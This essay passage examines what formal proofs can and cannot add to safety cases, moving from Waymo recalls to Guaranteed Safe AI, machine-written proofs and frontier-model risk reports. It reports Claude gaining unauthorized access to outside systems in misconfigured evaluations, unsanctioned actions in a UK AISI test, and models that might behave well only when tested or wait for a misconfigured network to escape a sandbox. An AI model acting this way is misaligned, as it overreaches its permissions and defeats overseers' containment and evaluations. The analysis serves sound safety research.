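Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but the update may not have solved the problem. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after the company said it had made the changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, the regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Because a shield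 checks the final action, it could have stopped the car from moving off, whatever caused the error.

In the flood case, an empty Waymo car also correctly detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, but it slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). RSS would not have stopped the car, because the following-distance rule concerns other vehicles. Deep water can also make a car uncontrollable, which would invalidate the braking limits in the proof.

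In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to cars that failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A proof of collision avoidance could have permitted some of these manoeuvres, since a car can avoid a hazard in the next lane by driving between two cones. Waymo updated its software in June and resumed freeway driving, but Rivers (2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. There were no collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

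The collision in Santa Monica is the closest to what RSS addresses. The Verge Today reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph when it braked, and that by Waymo's account it had slowed to about 6 mph when it struck the child, who had minor injuries. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needed less than half a metre more to stop, and it would have stopped in time if it had approached at about 16 mph. RSS has a rule about limited visibility, but a proof based on it needs an assumption about where a child might appear and how fast. Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as if it hid a child about to run out. They suggest slowing down when the risk is higher, for example when children are nearby, as on a street beside a school.

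IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during the San Francisco power cut. Stopping is the usual fallback in set-based verification, so a verified car could have done the same without violating its guarantee. A stopped car can still cause harm if it blocks an ambulance.

### What operators' safety cases rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness with the methods in its safety case. Paoletto reports that the company expands in stages, first running trials on closed courses and then testing in phases on public roads.

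According to the recall filings, staff monitor the fleet in service for unusual events, a field safety committee can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change, and a safety board decides on recalls. In the school-bus case, the board also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. None of the three filings mentions a formal proof, either as a safeguard that failed or as part of the remedy.

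Mobileye gives proof a larger role. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company's test fleet used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye's safety argument still needs statistical evidence for the sensors, because the RSS theorem covers only motion planning.

Waymo's approach can deal with failures that nobody thought to write into a specification, but often only after they have happened on public roads. Waymo finished its software update eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident. Restrictions on where and when the cars may drive are much faster to introduce, and Waymo imposed them on the same day as the flood incident. Such restrictions also make a proof easier to apply, since a car that stays off the road in freezing weather does not need a gap of several hundred metres.

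## What formal guarantees add to the assurance of advanced AI

A self-driving car can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake, whereas a general AI agent, such as a language model that works on a computer with little supervision, acts by writing text, running code and dealing with people. Some researchers want guarantees for such agents of the same form as a safety filter's. Proofs became much easier to write in 2026, but stating assumptions about an agent's surroundings that someone can check is harder than writing the proofs.

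### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
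- The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A shield already has this structure. For the drone among buildings, the grid with its wind is the world model, the list of cells with buildings is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier. A verifier can check each output separately, so the AI that produces the outputs can remain a black box.

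Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. They cite bridge building as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the forces better. This precedent is stronger support for better theory than for formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections.

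The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from level 0 (none) to level 5, with a black-box learned simulator at level 1 and models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2, automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5, and a formal proof at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, and the walking-robot policies that fell in all 80 episodes had looked nearly perfect in a learned simulator.

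### The four assumptions applied to a general agent

A guarantee that assumes known dynamics would need a model of what happens after an AI sends a message, runs a command or makes a purchase. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and verifying the specification for all of them. Set-based verification for automated driving represents other road users in the same way, but physics and traffic law keep those sets small. Nothing comparable limits what someone may do after reading an email. If the set includes every possible reaction, hardly any useful message will pass the check. If the set is smaller, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how people respond to persuasion.

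Even the technical environment can differ from the formal model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which the instructions told Claude, the company's AI, that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and was not found until August. No theorem covered these evaluations, but if one had assumed isolation, that assumption would have been false for months without anyone noticing.

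Engineers can make some mistakes recoverable, for example by backing up files an agent might delete, but they cannot recall leaked data. In a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. An agent's designers could imitate a return set by letting it take reversible actions freely and requiring approval for the rest. They would need a reliable list of reversible actions, which would be very short on the open internet.

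The assumption that influence decays with distance is hard to defend for agents that communicate online. If any agent can write to any other, they are all one link apart, and a controller that monitors its immediate neighbours has to monitor every agent. Text and code can also be copied without loss, so a flaw in a popular software library reaches every program that includes the flawed part. Engineers could create distance by restricting which agents may exchange messages.

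Exact estimation is the least realistic of the four. The formula by Mestres and colleagues requires about 490 million rollouts per update for a policy with 100,000 parameters, and about 760 trillion for one with 100 billion parameters and the same settings. Better mathematics might reduce that number, but the cost signal can also be biased. A robot can measure its distance from a pedestrian, whereas the harm done by advice is usually a matter of judgement. If the people or programs that judge it consistently overlook one kind of harm, rating more examples will not correct the estimate.

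### Can anyone specify the world?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI hold that the physical and social world is too complicated to specify. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate what a building or bridge can tolerate. It argues that the proposal goes far beyond such methods because its supporters hope to add a formal safety specification and derive very strong guarantees from it.

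Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a task of 500 steps with ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is only about 61%. Raising it to 99% would require the model to be wrong on no more than about one step in 50,000. Nobody has a way to show that a model of human behaviour is that accurate.

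Another, less convincing reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. A harmful plan needs only one route that works, perhaps after several attempts, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a network that no one can audit.

Proponents of formal guarantees also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and helps auditors, but making the beliefs explicit doesn't make them more accurate.

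The specification is as much of a problem as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it can fail once a capable system optimizes for them. They also note that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells. They therefore recommend starting with narrow tasks, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

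### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, even narrow proofs took a lot of work. Experts needed years to prove that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in the operating-system kernel seL4 do exactly what their specification requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model's mistakes do little harm when a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones. His prediction came true within a year, when Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

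The largest software project followed in October, when Claude wrote security proofs for the compiled versions of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person will read that much, but readers only have to trust the proof checker and understand the statement it has checked.

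The proofs cover less than "123 verified libraries" suggests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test enters a library through a particular function, and the proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

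The proofs do not establish that the libraries are free of other bugs. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy the theorem, unless an assertion checked the picture. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Claude could not prove every target it attempted. It also patched bugs it found, some of which had gone undetected for years. The proof for a patched library covers the repaired version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

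A proof also depends on the processor the software is compiled for. A library compiled for x86 is a different program from its RISC-V version, so the RISC-V proof would count as "not applicable" to it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. Leip's team has published an end-to-end proof for one x86 program running on Linux, which it believes is the first of its kind. This narrows the gap, but one program is still far fewer than 123 libraries.

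### When the specification is the bottleneck

When proofs are this easy to produce, most of the difficulty is in deciding what to prove and about which model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that a proof checker cannot detect whether the model matches the code or whether the specification matches what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the studies they cite support it.

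In one of these studies, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on. This description passed every formal check but had little to do with the real program. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

In a second example of a faulty specification, a program that translates mathematics into formal statements received the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The program added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. Safety theorems carry the same risk, because even a theorem with a flawless proof applies to no real system if none can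 meet its assumptions.

Errors in translating statements into formal language are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the checker 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in machine-written software specifications.

The library project avoided much of this trouble. Its proofs are about the compiled code, so no one had to trust an AI's summary of the source code or assume that the compiler had no bugs. For specifications, it used the expected results of existing tests. That works for crashes because programmers agree on what a crash is, but there is no equivalent test for an agent that negotiates a contract or advises a patient.

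Attempting a proof can be useful even when the resulting theorem is weak. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but is still not reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people mean very different things by the term.

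### What researchers and funders favour

Recent research priorities mostly concern the software around AI. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page, presents research on whether formal methods could do much to secure the infrastructure AI runs on. That question is much easier to answer than whether a model will behave well, because infrastructure consists largely of ordinary programs whose jobs can be defined.

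The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in a similar direction. Its early thesis was titled *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024). According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. Its open call for funding is for cybersecurity. ARIA has not abandoned the original idea, since an Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world is still active. But the programme's stated aim is to use AI to verify things like power grids and software, rather than to verify the AI itself.

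Specialists in AI reliability and security have also preferred practical measures. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of AI safety and security research by multiplying their importance by their tractability, each rated on a five-point scale. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents scored 19.7 out of 25. Proofs have become easier to produce since the survey, so some theoretical work may now be more tractable than the respondents thought.

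In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and, in its view, supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Arguments of this kind typically rule out a single method that works in every case, but still allow proofs about particular systems. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers routinely prove that individual programs do. Operators can therefore combine continuous monitoring with proofs about components, and they need monitoring anyway to notice when a proof's assumptions stop being true.

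### What the assurance of frontier models rests on now

The developers of the most capable models do not claim to have proved them safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusions about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) with eight main claims. Typical ones are that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". The evidence includes tests of the models' behaviour, experience with earlier models, automated monitoring, and sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, misalignment has the most formal argument of the three threats the report covers. That argument is formal in how its claims fit together, but each claim is a judgement of likelihood.

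In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluation group. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

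The claim about covert capabilities relies on limits to what the models can do. That argument weakens as models improve, and the limits are hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. By November, METR had far more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

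Outside review of advanced AI is new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Like the safety cases for driverless cars, it relies on tests and monitoring, but it has no fleet mileage to check its predictions against. The harm is also a rare catastrophe, so a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

A proof could help most here, because a theorem about containment can hold whatever the model inside does. A proof that a sandbox blocks every connection to the outside still holds for a cleverer model, but its assumptions become more fragile because such a model is better at finding a flaw in the hardware or a person willing to pass on a message. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

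### How a partial proof enters a safety case

Proofs add the most assurance when the property is precisely defined and the environment is simple. The table compares such uses with claims about an agent's overall behavior.

| Use | What a proof can show | What other evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Software component | No crash or memory error for any input in a stated range | The deployed program and machine match the model, and the output is useful |
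| Cryptographic code | The code computes exactly the specified cipher | The cipher is hard to break, and the keys stay secret |
| DNA synthesizer | The controller never makes a sequence on a list | The list covers the dangerous sequences, and nobody can bypass the controller |
| Sandbox for an agent | The agent's programs cannot open a forbidden connection | Staff configured it correctly, and people do not carry messages out |
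| Overall conduct of an agent | Narrow properties, such as never calling a certain function | That the agent's conduct is acceptable, from tests, monitoring and incident records |

In a safety case, a theorem supports one claim, and each of its assumptions becomes a further claim that needs its own evidence. If the theorem allows a failure probability of δ, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each assumption is false, then

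chance that the property fails ≤ δ + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This bound holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

Suppose engineers prove that a sandbox has no software flaw that would let an agent out, so that δ is zero. They estimate a 0.1% chance that the running program differs from the verified one, 0.1% that the hardware behaves differently from its model, 2% that someone has misconfigured the network, and 3% that the specification overlooks a way out. The chance of a containment failure is then at most 5.2%. If the software had a 10% chance of containing such a flaw without the proof, the bound would be 15.2%, so the proof cuts the bound by about two thirds. A more elaborate proof of the same property would not lower the bound further, but an independent check that cut the risk of misconfiguration from 2% to 0.2% would lower it to 3.4%.

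Containment matters only if the agent tries to get out. If tests suggest that it would try in at most 1% of deployments, the risk of escape is at most about 0.05% (1% times 5.2%), provided that escape attempts and containment failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent that wants to escape might wait until it finds a misconfigured network. Without independence, the upper bound is the smaller of the two figures, 1%, which comes from tests that the agent may have recognized.

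The estimates for the assumptions therefore need checking more than any other part of the case, and some checks are easy to do. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address and stop the run if it connects. In the four evaluations that were supposed to be offline, a test like this would probably have revealed the open connection before Claude used it.
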